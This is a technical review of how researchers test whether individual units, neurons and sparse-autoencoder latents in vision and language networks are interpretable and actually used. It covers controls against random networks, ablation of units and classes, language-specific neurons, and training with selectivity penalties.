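The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original, and partial rotations lowered the number gradually. The original units are therefore easier to name than random directions, and a network can be accurate without having units that are easy to name.

Some of the drop may come from the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and sets it to zero for many images. A random direction mixes 256 units and loses this on-or-off pattern, regardless of what the network has learned. Rotating an untrained network would show how much this matters, but Bau and colleagues report the test only for a trained one. They also found far fewer nameable units in a network with batch normalization, and suspect that normalization makes it easy for a network's axes to rotate during training.

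Superposition is a harder problem for anyone who reads single units. In a layer with superposition, the output is a sum

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

in which each feature $j$ has its own direction $f_j$, the number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of units, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any one input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial example with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The directions are random, so every feature affects nearly every unit a little, with a typical weight of 0.1. The inputs that activate a unit most are those in which several of its many features happen to coincide, and they may have nothing else in common. Rotating the axes cannot help, because there are only 100 of them.

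Units in such a layer would be no easier to name than random directions. The 80 per cent drop therefore suggests that AlexNet's last convolutional layer is not such an extreme case, at least for the concepts Network Dissection can detect.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the directions $f_j$. An autoencoder is a small second network that takes a layer's activations $x$, converts them into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and reconstructs $x$ from that list:

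$$z = \text{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b'$$

In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second keeps most of the $z_j$ at zero. Each $z_j$ is called a latent, $d_j$ is its direction, and researchers name latents as they would name units.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 latents per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description from texts that activated the latent, then used it to judge which words in other texts would activate the latent. In the larger models, the scores for these judgments were very similar for trained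 and random networks.

Unlike the latents from trained networks, those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words. One latent was active for "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic description was about people with authority over something. A given word always enters a language model as the same vector, and random layers can keep different words distinct, so an autoencoder can find a latent for a single word even if the layers have learned nothing. Another control fits this explanation: when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

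Trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. In trained models this spread increased with depth, and some latents responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. In random models the spread generally stayed low. A latent's response to one idea in many different words is therefore better evidence of learning than a high score for its description.

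Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Their result also has exceptions, since random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same kind of score clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks, and a study of chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks.

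Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In their loosest version, each direction $d_j$ had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). This autoencoder almost matched a fully trained one. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. In a related design, the constrained autoencoder reconstructed 79 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for the fully trained one.

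This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction within the limit can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point, which is a large move in 2,304 dimensions. The stricter versions show clearer gaps. With fully fixed directions, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 58 per cent. In a test that edits one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, the score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. With a fixed encoder (the weights $W$), only about 30 per cent of latents had a description that scored above 0.7.

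One measure did not drop even with fixed directions. When Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best predicted a concept, such as the language of a text, accuracy was 0.70 with either learned or random directions. They attribute this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands some will match almost any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

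### The choice of test images

A different set of test images can suggest a different name for the same unit. In a collection of kitchen photographs, the images that most strongly activate a "stop-sign unit" that responds to red might all show tomatoes.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in a real network. They ran a large set of sentences through BERT, chose a neuron in its last layer, and read the sentences that activated it most. These seemed to follow a clear pattern, but the pattern did not hold across datasets. They attribute the false pattern partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text datasets covering only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. A direction can therefore match a concept within one dataset, or within one region of the activation space, without matching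 it in general. They recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets.

Dipani and Ratan Murty provide similar evidence for image networks. Their results depended strongly on which standard set of pictures they used to select the units. They measured the average response of each network's face-selective units to 515 ordinary photographs and compared it with the response of a face-selective brain area in eight people. After correcting for noise, the median correlation between people was 0.98. The best network's correlation with people was 0.32 lower, and the networks varied substantially among themselves. Units correctly described as face-selective can therefore respond quite differently to everyday pictures.

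Using more image collections does not help if a feature accompanies the class in all of them, as red accompanies stop signs. The researcher then has to make images that separate the two. Baek and colleagues did this for their untrained networks with scrambled faces, which keep the parts of a face but not their arrangement, and "texform" images, which keep only the texture. The face-selective units responded more to intact faces than to either kind of altered face, and no more to the altered faces than to other objects. The units were therefore probably not responding to eyes or skin texture alone, though a rough arrangement of light and dark patches could still be enough to activate them.

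### Features that dominate the activations

Even features that a network has learned and uses can differ greatly in how visible they are. Suppose that the traffic-sign network relies equally on colour and shape. Colour shifts the activations up or down by 3, and shape shifts them by 1, but the next layer gives shape three times the weight. Colour then accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the activations, because variance grows with the square of the shift, although both features affect the output equally. A search for the most responsive units would find mainly colour. (The numbers are invented.)

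In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to report several features of their inputs. One of the harder features naturally requires first adding up four yes-or-no values. The task required every feature, so the networks had to compute all of them. Even after the networks had learned them all, their activations were substantially biased towards some features over others. The bias depended on how complex a feature was, how early the network had learned it, how common it was in the data, and where it came in the output.

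Networks usually learn simple features first, so the effects of complexity and learning order are easy to confuse. To separate them, *Representation biases* (2025) trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but learning order did not fully explain it. According to the paper, another difference is that the natural ways of representing a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature can have several that are not. The paper also cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

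Sparse autoencoders have a similar bias towards common features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on a version of their artificial example in which some features were much more common than others. Three designs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. A feature's absence from a list of units or latents is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it, especially if the feature is rare or complex.

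## Removing units and watching which classes suffer

A unit can remain selective after controls for chance, architecture and test images and still make no difference to the network's answers. To test whether the network uses a unit, researchers usually ablate it and measure how much worse the answers become, without retraining the network. The published results appear to conflict. In one study, highly selective units mattered no more than the others, while in another, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies removed units and measured the damage.

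### Choices that change the result

Damage to a single class is easy to miss in the average accuracy. If removing a unit lowers the accuracy for one of the 365 classes in the scene collection Places365 by 50 points and affects nothing else, the average falls by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes too small to alter the network's top answer, but the loss does.

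Researchers also have to choose the constant that replaces the unit's activation. Most use zero, and some use the unit's average over the training images. Morcos and colleagues found that the average did considerably more damage than zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Amjad and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction in a few of their fully connected networks. One likely reason for the extra damage is that a selective unit has an activation of zero for most images, so a constant average sends a weak false signal to the later layers for every image. In many recent language models, activations can be negative, so zero does not mean that a unit is inactive.

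Removing one unit at a time makes the damage easy to attribute but misses what several units do together. Nobody can test every group, since a layer of 512 units has $2^{512}$ of them. Researchers therefore rank the units by some property, such as selectivity, and remove them in that order, or they repeatedly remove the unit whose removal does the most additional damage. They compare the result with the effect of removing an equally large group of random units. If they chose the units by measuring damage, they also need to make the final measurement on images that weren't used to choose them.

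### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose across all classes. They then compared how units ranked on this measure and on the selectivity index. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.095 in a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, so selectivity barely predicted damage. It was −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information gave similar results, so the choice of the selectivity index alone does not explain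 these findings.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, and suggested that such units may even harm performance. Properly testing whether they harm performance requires training networks to be more or less selective, not just removing units from networks that are already trained.

Amjad and colleagues explain part of the result by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.2 and 0.3 and cause damage of 8 and 10 when removed. Two units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 and cause damage of 1 and 3. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage. Across all four units, however, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6, because the later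 layer's units are more selective but removing them does less damage.

They demonstrated this effect by removing more and more units from small fully connected networks. When they ranked all the units of a digit network together by mutual information, removing the least informative units did more damage than removing random ones. Most of these uninformative units were in the first hidden layer, which extracts the general features that the next layer depends on. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative or most selective units generally did the most damage.

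This does not fully explain the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately and found no positive relationship. Batch normalization may explain some of the rest, because Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

### Damage to particular classes

Removing a single unit can barely change overall accuracy but sharply lower accuracy on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit removals and recorded the accuracy for every class. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, removing a conv5 unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent. Accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms, which together account for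 about half of the overall drop. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on at least one class.

Chance probably inflates these figures a little, since each is the largest of 365 drops and Zhou and colleagues appear to have selected and measured it on the same images. But with 200 test images per class, a drop of 50 percentage points is a net loss of 100 correct answers, which is far too many to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer's axes and removed random directions instead of units. The worst-hit classes generally lost less accuracy than when units were removed, which suggests that the units themselves are specialised.

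Removing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy, in line with the earlier study, but more damage to the worst-hit class. Predicting which class that will be is harder. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They trained it on three networks and tested it on two others, where it was right for 38 per cent of the units, far better than guessing. Using each unit's fit to Network Dissection's concepts instead gave almost the same accuracy, 39 per cent.

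The examples suggest why the class a unit prefers can differ from the class that suffers most when the unit is removed. Beds appear in several kinds of room, and the network may have other ways to recognise some of those rooms. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one unit responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it makes the network worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, so no single class name would describe what the network uses the unit for.

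The training method also affects how much a class depends on one unit. Batch normalization reduced the damage to the worst-hit classes, as did dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Applying dropout to conv5 greatly reduced the damage from removing single units there but increased it in conv4.

### Removing or keeping a class's most important units

If a class depends on several units, removing them all should lower its accuracy more than removing one. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever conv5 unit's removal most reduced the accuracy for a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units made a negligible difference.

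Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a stricter design on a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed the network's recognition of a class in the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on separate validation images. For individual classes, they measured how well the network distinguished the class from all others in a balanced test, where guessing scores 50 per cent. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

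| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them eliminates more than half of the network's advantage over guessing, and removing the top 20 eliminates almost 90 per cent. Other classes follow the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

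This is probably the strongest evidence for a use claim about an image classifier. The removal shows that the other 492 units cannot replace the 20, and the reverse test shows that the 20 are nearly sufficient for recognising the class. However, Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their responses, so the experiment does not show that searching for units that respond to ski resorts would have found the same 20, though they report that important units mostly correlate positively with their class. They also found that the units that best fit a concept were important to many classes, and that units important to one class or none were harder to interpret. Easily named units are therefore more likely to detect shared parts of scenes than whole classes.

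Bau and colleagues also removed 20 "tree" units from a network that generates pictures of churches. This eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

### Redundant units

Single removals can be misleading when several units do the same job. Suppose that units A and B in the traffic-sign network always have the same activation, which is 3 for stop signs and 0 for everything else. The network's score for "stop sign" is the sum of the two activations. For a picture of a stop sign, the strongest competing class has a score of 2. For any other picture, the correct class has a score of 2. A quarter of the pictures show stop signs, so each unit has an average activation of 0.75. The table gives the softmax value for the correct class, calculated from these two scores alone. (The numbers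 are invented.)

| Intervention | Picture of a stop sign | Any other picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 (right) | 0.88 (right) |
| A set to zero | 0.73 (right) | 0.88 (right) |
| B set to zero | 0.73 (right) | 0.88 (right) |
| Both set to zero | 0.12 (wrong) | 0.88 (right) |
| Both set to their average | 0.38 (wrong) | 0.62 (right) |

A and B each look dispensable when judged by accuracy, because the network still recognises every stop sign when only one of them is removed. Removing both makes it wrong about every stop sign. Measuring the loss would have given some warning, since removing either unit alone lowers the value from 0.98 to 0.73. The last row also shows that an average can introduce a false signal, which makes the network less certain about pictures for which both units are normally inactive.

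Amjad and colleagues describe both the duplicate case and its opposite. Suppose a network has to separate two classes, and an image belongs to the first class exactly when one of two units is active and the other is not. If each unit is active for half of the images in each class, neither unit is selective or informative about the class on its own. A search for selective units would therefore miss both, even though the network cannot separate the classes without both.

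Real networks contain units that partly duplicate each other. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes two such units in a small digit classifier. The network still classified more than half of the sixes correctly when either unit was removed alone, but misclassified those same sixes when both were removed. Amjad and colleagues found redundancy on a larger scale in the 500-unit fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. They had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units to destroy the network's ability to classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full performance.

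Redundancy also complicates comparisons between classes. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed a random half of a layer's units, after finding that removing smaller fractions made little difference, and averaged the damage over 100 repetitions. In a digit network, the damage was greatest for sevens and least for threes, although the two digits are about equally easy to separate in the original images. The network may use more of its capacity for sevens, or it may represent threes more redundantly. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In a network for pictures of clothing, the units most active for a class, the units most selective for it and the units whose removal mainly affected it formed different clusters. Meyes and colleagues conclude that none of these properties is enough to identify the important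 units.

Later layers can also partly correct the disturbance that an ablation causes. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one of its two test conditions, later layers helped the models recover from the removal of early-layer neurons involved in grammar. The intact network may therefore have used the units even if removing them reduces performance only slightly.

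### Selectivity combined with activity

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of units with similar responses. For each of 50 classes and each layer of AlexNet, they measured two properties of every unit: how much its average activation for the class exceeds its average for other classes, and its average activation overall. They divided each layer into 16 equal-sized groups based on these properties. They then set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

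Removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did far more damage than removing neighbouring groups. Removing units that were just as selective but less active did much less damage, which may explain why selectivity alone predicts damage so poorly. The size of the effect varied greatly. Removing the critical group from the third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by almost 300 places, while "junco", a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60. Removing the most selective and active group also did the most damage in VGG16, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, though other groups mattered too in the last two.

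Activity matters partly because setting a very active unit to zero is a larger change than setting a weakly active one to zero. The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation, because removing most of the other groups in AlexNet and VGG16, including the active but unselective ones, did little damage.

Hayne and colleagues also trained probes to recognise the class from each group of units. Probes worked well on units that strongly prefer the class, but also on units that strongly prefer other classes, and removing the second kind did not affect the network's recognition of the class. They take this as evidence that units can carry information about a class that the network does not use to recognise it. But units that prefer other classes are often nearly silent for the class in question, so setting them to zero hardly changes anything, which weakens the evidence. If activity in these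 units makes the network less likely to recognise the class, a researcher would have to switch them on to see the effect.

### Neurons for particular languages

In language models, the best-tested classes are the languages of the texts. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron is active, meaning above zero, for tokens (words or parts of words) in each of seven languages. They rescaled these shares to add up to one and computed their entropy, which they call language activation probability entropy (LAPE):

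$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

where $p'_k$ is the rescaled share for language $k$. A neuron that is active for 60 per cent of French tokens and 2 per cent of tokens in each of the other six languages has a LAPE of 0.75. One that is equally active in all seven has a LAPE of 1.95. Tang and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest values, excluding those that are rarely active in any language, and set the neurons for one language at a time to zero.

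In one test, LLaMA-2 70B answered open-ended questions and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Removing the French neurons lowered the average grade for French from 4.19 to 2.50, whereas removing random neurons left it at 4.22. Removing the Spanish neurons also damaged French, lowering its grade to 2.57. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports a similar contrast with a different way of selecting neurons. Removing the selected neurons, about 0.13 per cent of all neurons, left models unable to produce meaningful multilingual text, while removing as many random neurons made no difference.

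Removing a language's neurons may remove only part of the model's knowledge of that language. After Tang and colleagues removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, they asked the model, in Simplified Chinese, to describe standing on the summit of Everest. Its answer mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English but was relevant, so it had evidently understood the question.

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested the smaller LLaMA-2 7B's understanding with multiple-choice questions in three languages. They compared Tang and colleagues' neurons with neurons they chose by tracing the model's output backwards to estimate each neuron's contribution. The table shows the results of setting the neurons for Vietnamese to zero. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on each test.

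| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen by activation (LAPE) | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Random | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by contribution | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Removing the neurons chosen by activation made less difference than removing random ones. Removing those chosen by contribution lowered accuracy in Vietnamese to the level of guessing, but it also roughly halved the margin over guessing in English. Le and Li describe such neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it. Their method worked poorly for Chinese, where removing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy only from 34.7 to 33.1 per cent.

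Some of these weak results may come from how researchers select and remove the neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a neuron's activations can be clearly different for one language without ever rising above zero. In the two models it mainly examines, only about a quarter of activations are positive. Its method compares the whole range of a neuron's activations across languages. To remove a neuron, it replaces the neuron's activation with its average activation on the other languages.

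The difference is greatest for English. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the English neurons selected by LAPE did no measurable damage. Removing those selected by the new method raised the loss on English text by 1.47, so the model typically gave the correct next token less than a quarter of its previous probability. On a reading test, removing the new method's neurons lowered scores in the target language by an average of 4.9 points but did not lower scores in the other languages.

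Chinese was again an exception, since removing the neurons that single it out raised the loss by only 0.01. Removing 232 neurons that distinguish Chinese and Japanese from the other five languages raised it by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) likewise reports more damage from removing a language's specific and shared neurons together than from removing only the specific ones. A list of neurons for single languages would therefore miss most of what the model uses for Chinese.

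The 2026 study also controls for the size of the change, which Hayne and colleagues did not do. Shifting the selected neurons raised the loss by 1.198, while shifting random neurons by as many standard deviations raised it by 0.013. The damage therefore depends on which neurons change, not just on how far they move.

### Amplifying neurons and checking their names

Researchers can also amplify neurons instead of removing them. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, set a language's LAPE neurons to high values recorded on text in that language. This shifted the model's preference towards the answer in the target language in over 90 per cent of cases on average. Their score counts any shift, however small, so it does not measure how often the model would answer in that language.

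The 2026 study of activation distributions used a stricter measure, the share of outputs that a language-identification program assigned to the intended language. Changing the English neurons selected by LAPE switched the output into English in 97 per cent of cases, but from English to another intended language in only 1 per cent. Changing English neurons with negative average activations raised the success rate for switching out of English to 75 per cent.

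Amplifying a language's neurons influenced the output language but did little to improve the models' ability. Across six models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning, Rahmanisa and colleagues found that amplifying the neurons for the test's own language changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. Amplifying those for another language usually lowered it, by as much as 7.2 points.

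Many of these neurons may also have the wrong name. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote Hindi and other languages in Latin letters and repeated the LAPE selection. Although the sentences were the same, the neurons selected for both spellings typically made up less than 30 per cent of the combined set. Shuffling the word order changed the selection much less. A "Hindi neuron" may thus respond to the Devanagari script, much as the "stop-sign unit" responds to red. When Verma and colleagues intervened on the models, the generated text depended most on units that stayed the same under such changes of surface form.

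There is less evidence about properties other than language. Hayne and colleagues cite an experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest in which removing a neuron highly selective for sentiment had a negligible effect on performance.

### Which use claims survive

A network sometimes depends on a particular unit for a particular class, as with the waterfall unit, but these tests contradict the broader claim that a unit is important to a network because it is selective. Selectivity only suggests that a class may depend on the unit. The researcher still has to remove the unit and measure the damage to every class, since the worst-hit class is often unexpected.

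Claims about groups of units have the best support, provided that removing the group does clearly more damage than removing a random group of the same size and does little harm to most other classes. The 20 units for ski resorts meet this standard, and so do many of the language neurons selected from their full range of activations. A claim about a group that several classes share, such as the neurons for Chinese and Japanese, has to name all of those classes. If removing a single unit does no harm, the unit may still have been in use, because a duplicate may have taken its place.

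## Changing class selectivity during training

Ablation shows how much a trained network depends on a unit. It cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units, because training adjusted all the other weights with that unit present. Even if removing a unit lowers accuracy, a network trained without selective units might have done just as well. Testing this requires training such a network, which Leavitt and Morcos did by making class selectivity part of the loss.

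### Adding selectivity to the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \; - \; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, in which $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the softmax value for class $c$. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's mean selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos average the index over the feature maps in each layer and then over the layers, so that deep layers do not dominate just because they have more feature maps. The method needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights, so it can use the selectivity index but not precision, which counts images.

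Training reduces selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative, because selectivity then adds to the loss, and increases selectivity when $\alpha$ is positive. The size of $\alpha$ sets how much selectivity counts relative to correct answers. With $\alpha = -1$, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, as much as multiplying the softmax value for the correct class by 1.14.

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting weights for each value of $\alpha$. Tiny ImageNet, one of their two datasets, has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The table shows the effects of reducing selectivity.

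| Network and images | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (ordinary training) | 51.57% |
| | 0.22 ($\alpha = -1$) | 53.60% |
| | 0.12 ($\alpha = -3$) | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 (ordinary training) | baseline |
| | about 0.09 | unchanged |
| | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 (ordinary training) | baseline |
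| | about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

A unit with an index of 0.35 is on average 2.1 times as active for its top class as for the other classes, while a unit with an index of 0.12 is only 1.3 times as active. All three networks could therefore lose most of their selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy, although ResNet18 became steadily less accurate once its mean index fell below 0.10.

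Leavitt and Morcos conclude that the selectivity a network learns naturally can limit its accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that networks don't need selectivity, since reducing selectivity raised accuracy in only one of the three networks. Many extra loss terms improve accuracy on new images by making it harder to memorise the training images, and the selectivity term may have done the same. Testing a penalty on a property of the activations unrelated to class would help separate the two explanations.

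Increasing selectivity was much more harmful than reducing it. Accuracy fell significantly in ResNet18 and VGG16 even at the smallest positive value of $\alpha$ tested, and in ResNet18 it reached about 25 per cent by $\alpha = 5$. In ResNet20, stronger pressure towards selectivity also produced more dead units, which might have explained the damage. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. Accuracy had also already dropped by 5 points at $\alpha = 0.7$, when most of ResNet20's units were still active for more than 80 per cent of images.

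*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a different method, which makes units more class-specific with a much smaller loss of accuracy. During some training epochs, a gate after the last convolutional layer lets through only the feature maps assigned to the image's class. The network learns the assignment along with its weights, and several classes can share a feature map. There is no gate in the other epochs or at test time. The average mutual information between a feature map and its best class rose from 0.11 to 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.55 to 0.63 on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 91.7 to 91.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and fell from 69.8 to 67.8 per cent on ImageNet.

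By contrast, Leavitt and Morcos saw an immediate drop in accuracy even when they increased selectivity only in the last three layers. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the measure and the training method as well as the layer. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting training with negative biases gave very small artificial models more neurons that respond to a single feature, usually with no significant loss of performance.

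### Checking whether the selectivity moved elsewhere

A network could satisfy the penalty without giving up class selectivity, by moving it from single units to combinations of them. Suppose that one unit always has an activation of 11 for stop signs and 9 for speed limits, and a second unit has 9 for stop signs and 11 for speed limits. Each has an index of only 0.1. The first activation minus the second, however, is 2 for stop signs and −2 for speed limits. If one adds 2 to make the values non-negative, as the index requires, this direction has an index of 1. (The numbers are invented.)

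Leavitt and Morcos looked for such hidden selectivity in two ways. The first, canonical correlation analysis, finds weighted sums of the units in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the units in another. The resulting distance is zero if one layer's activations are a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other's. Networks with different random starting weights never match exactly, so they first measured the distance between pairs of networks trained with the same penalty, then the distance between penalised and ordinary networks. The distance between penalised and ordinary networks was larger for every penalty tested in ResNet20 and for all but the weakest in ResNet18, and the gap grew with the strength of the penalty. The two distances should have been similar if the penalty had merely rotated the selectivity away from the units.

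This shows that the penalty changed the layers by more than a rotation, but a network could learn different features and still have highly selective directions. For the second check, Leavitt and Morcos therefore used validation images to search each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest mean selectivity index, then measured the index along those directions on test images. This value was lower when the penalty was stronger. They call it an upper bound, though the numerical search could have missed the best directions. It was always higher than the selectivity of the units themselves, as expected from a search for the maximum.

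In the last two convolutional layers of both networks, however, the best directions were about equally selective whatever the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output layer may limit the penalty's effect. This makes sense because weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations have to separate the classes, even if no single unit does.

Experiments on parts of the network also suggest that selectivity matters more near the output. Reducing it only in the first three layers made ResNet18 more accurate and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Reducing it only in the last three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, over a narrow range of $\alpha$, and made ResNet20 less accurate.

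### Selective units in the first epochs

It is unclear why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. Ranadive and colleagues looked for an answer early in training. They had found that in ResNet-50, whose layers form four successive modules, selectivity rises sharply in the first epoch and then falls partway back in all but the last module. The rise comes after about 2,000 of the roughly 10,000 batches of images in that epoch.

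They removed units at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the damage from random removals stayed about the same. This pattern was less clear in the second module. But even in the early epochs, removing random units from these three modules did more damage than removing selective ones. Selective units were more important than random ones only in the last module, where this held throughout training.

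Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules at a strength of $\alpha = -20$. Networks penalised from the start were significantly less accurate, and they did not catch up in 60 epochs if the penalty stayed on. Networks penalised from the fifth epoch were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. Starting the penalty after one epoch also did little harm, so the first epoch seems to be the critical one. ResNet18 and ResNet34 likewise did worse when penalised from the start than from the fifth epoch.

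These results are consistent with the earlier ones. A mild penalty of $\alpha = -1$ made little difference in ResNet-50 even when applied from the start of training, and Leavitt and Morcos had also found that strong penalties throughout training were harmful. The later study shows that much of this harm arises at the beginning. The early and middle layers need very little selectivity once training is under way, but preventing it in the first epoch makes learning harder.

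It is less certain that the lack of selective units causes the difficulty. The penalty may disrupt learning because it is so strong. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9, and with $\alpha = -20$, a mean index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, so at the start the penalty is about as large as the classification loss. Pushing selectivity up in the first epochs also reduced accuracy, and pushing it in either direction made the network predict a few classes too often, which would fit a general disturbance. The harm was reversible, since a network penalised for only the first four epochs caught up by epoch 20. That network may have gone through its selective phase later than usual.

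Ranadive and colleagues observe that the activations of early and late modules are much more alike in the first epochs than afterwards. They speculate that selective units appear so early because the network is close to linear at that stage, so early layers learn crude class features and later layers pass them on. In their account, the network replaces these shortcuts with better features as training continues.

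### What a finished network shows about its training

Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network as a vestige of the first epochs, but their results for smaller networks cast some doubt on this. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity in the first two modules did not show the early rise seen in ResNet-50, yet it settled at about the same level, between 0.2 and 0.3. The early peak may therefore not be the reason that selectivity remains in ResNet-50.

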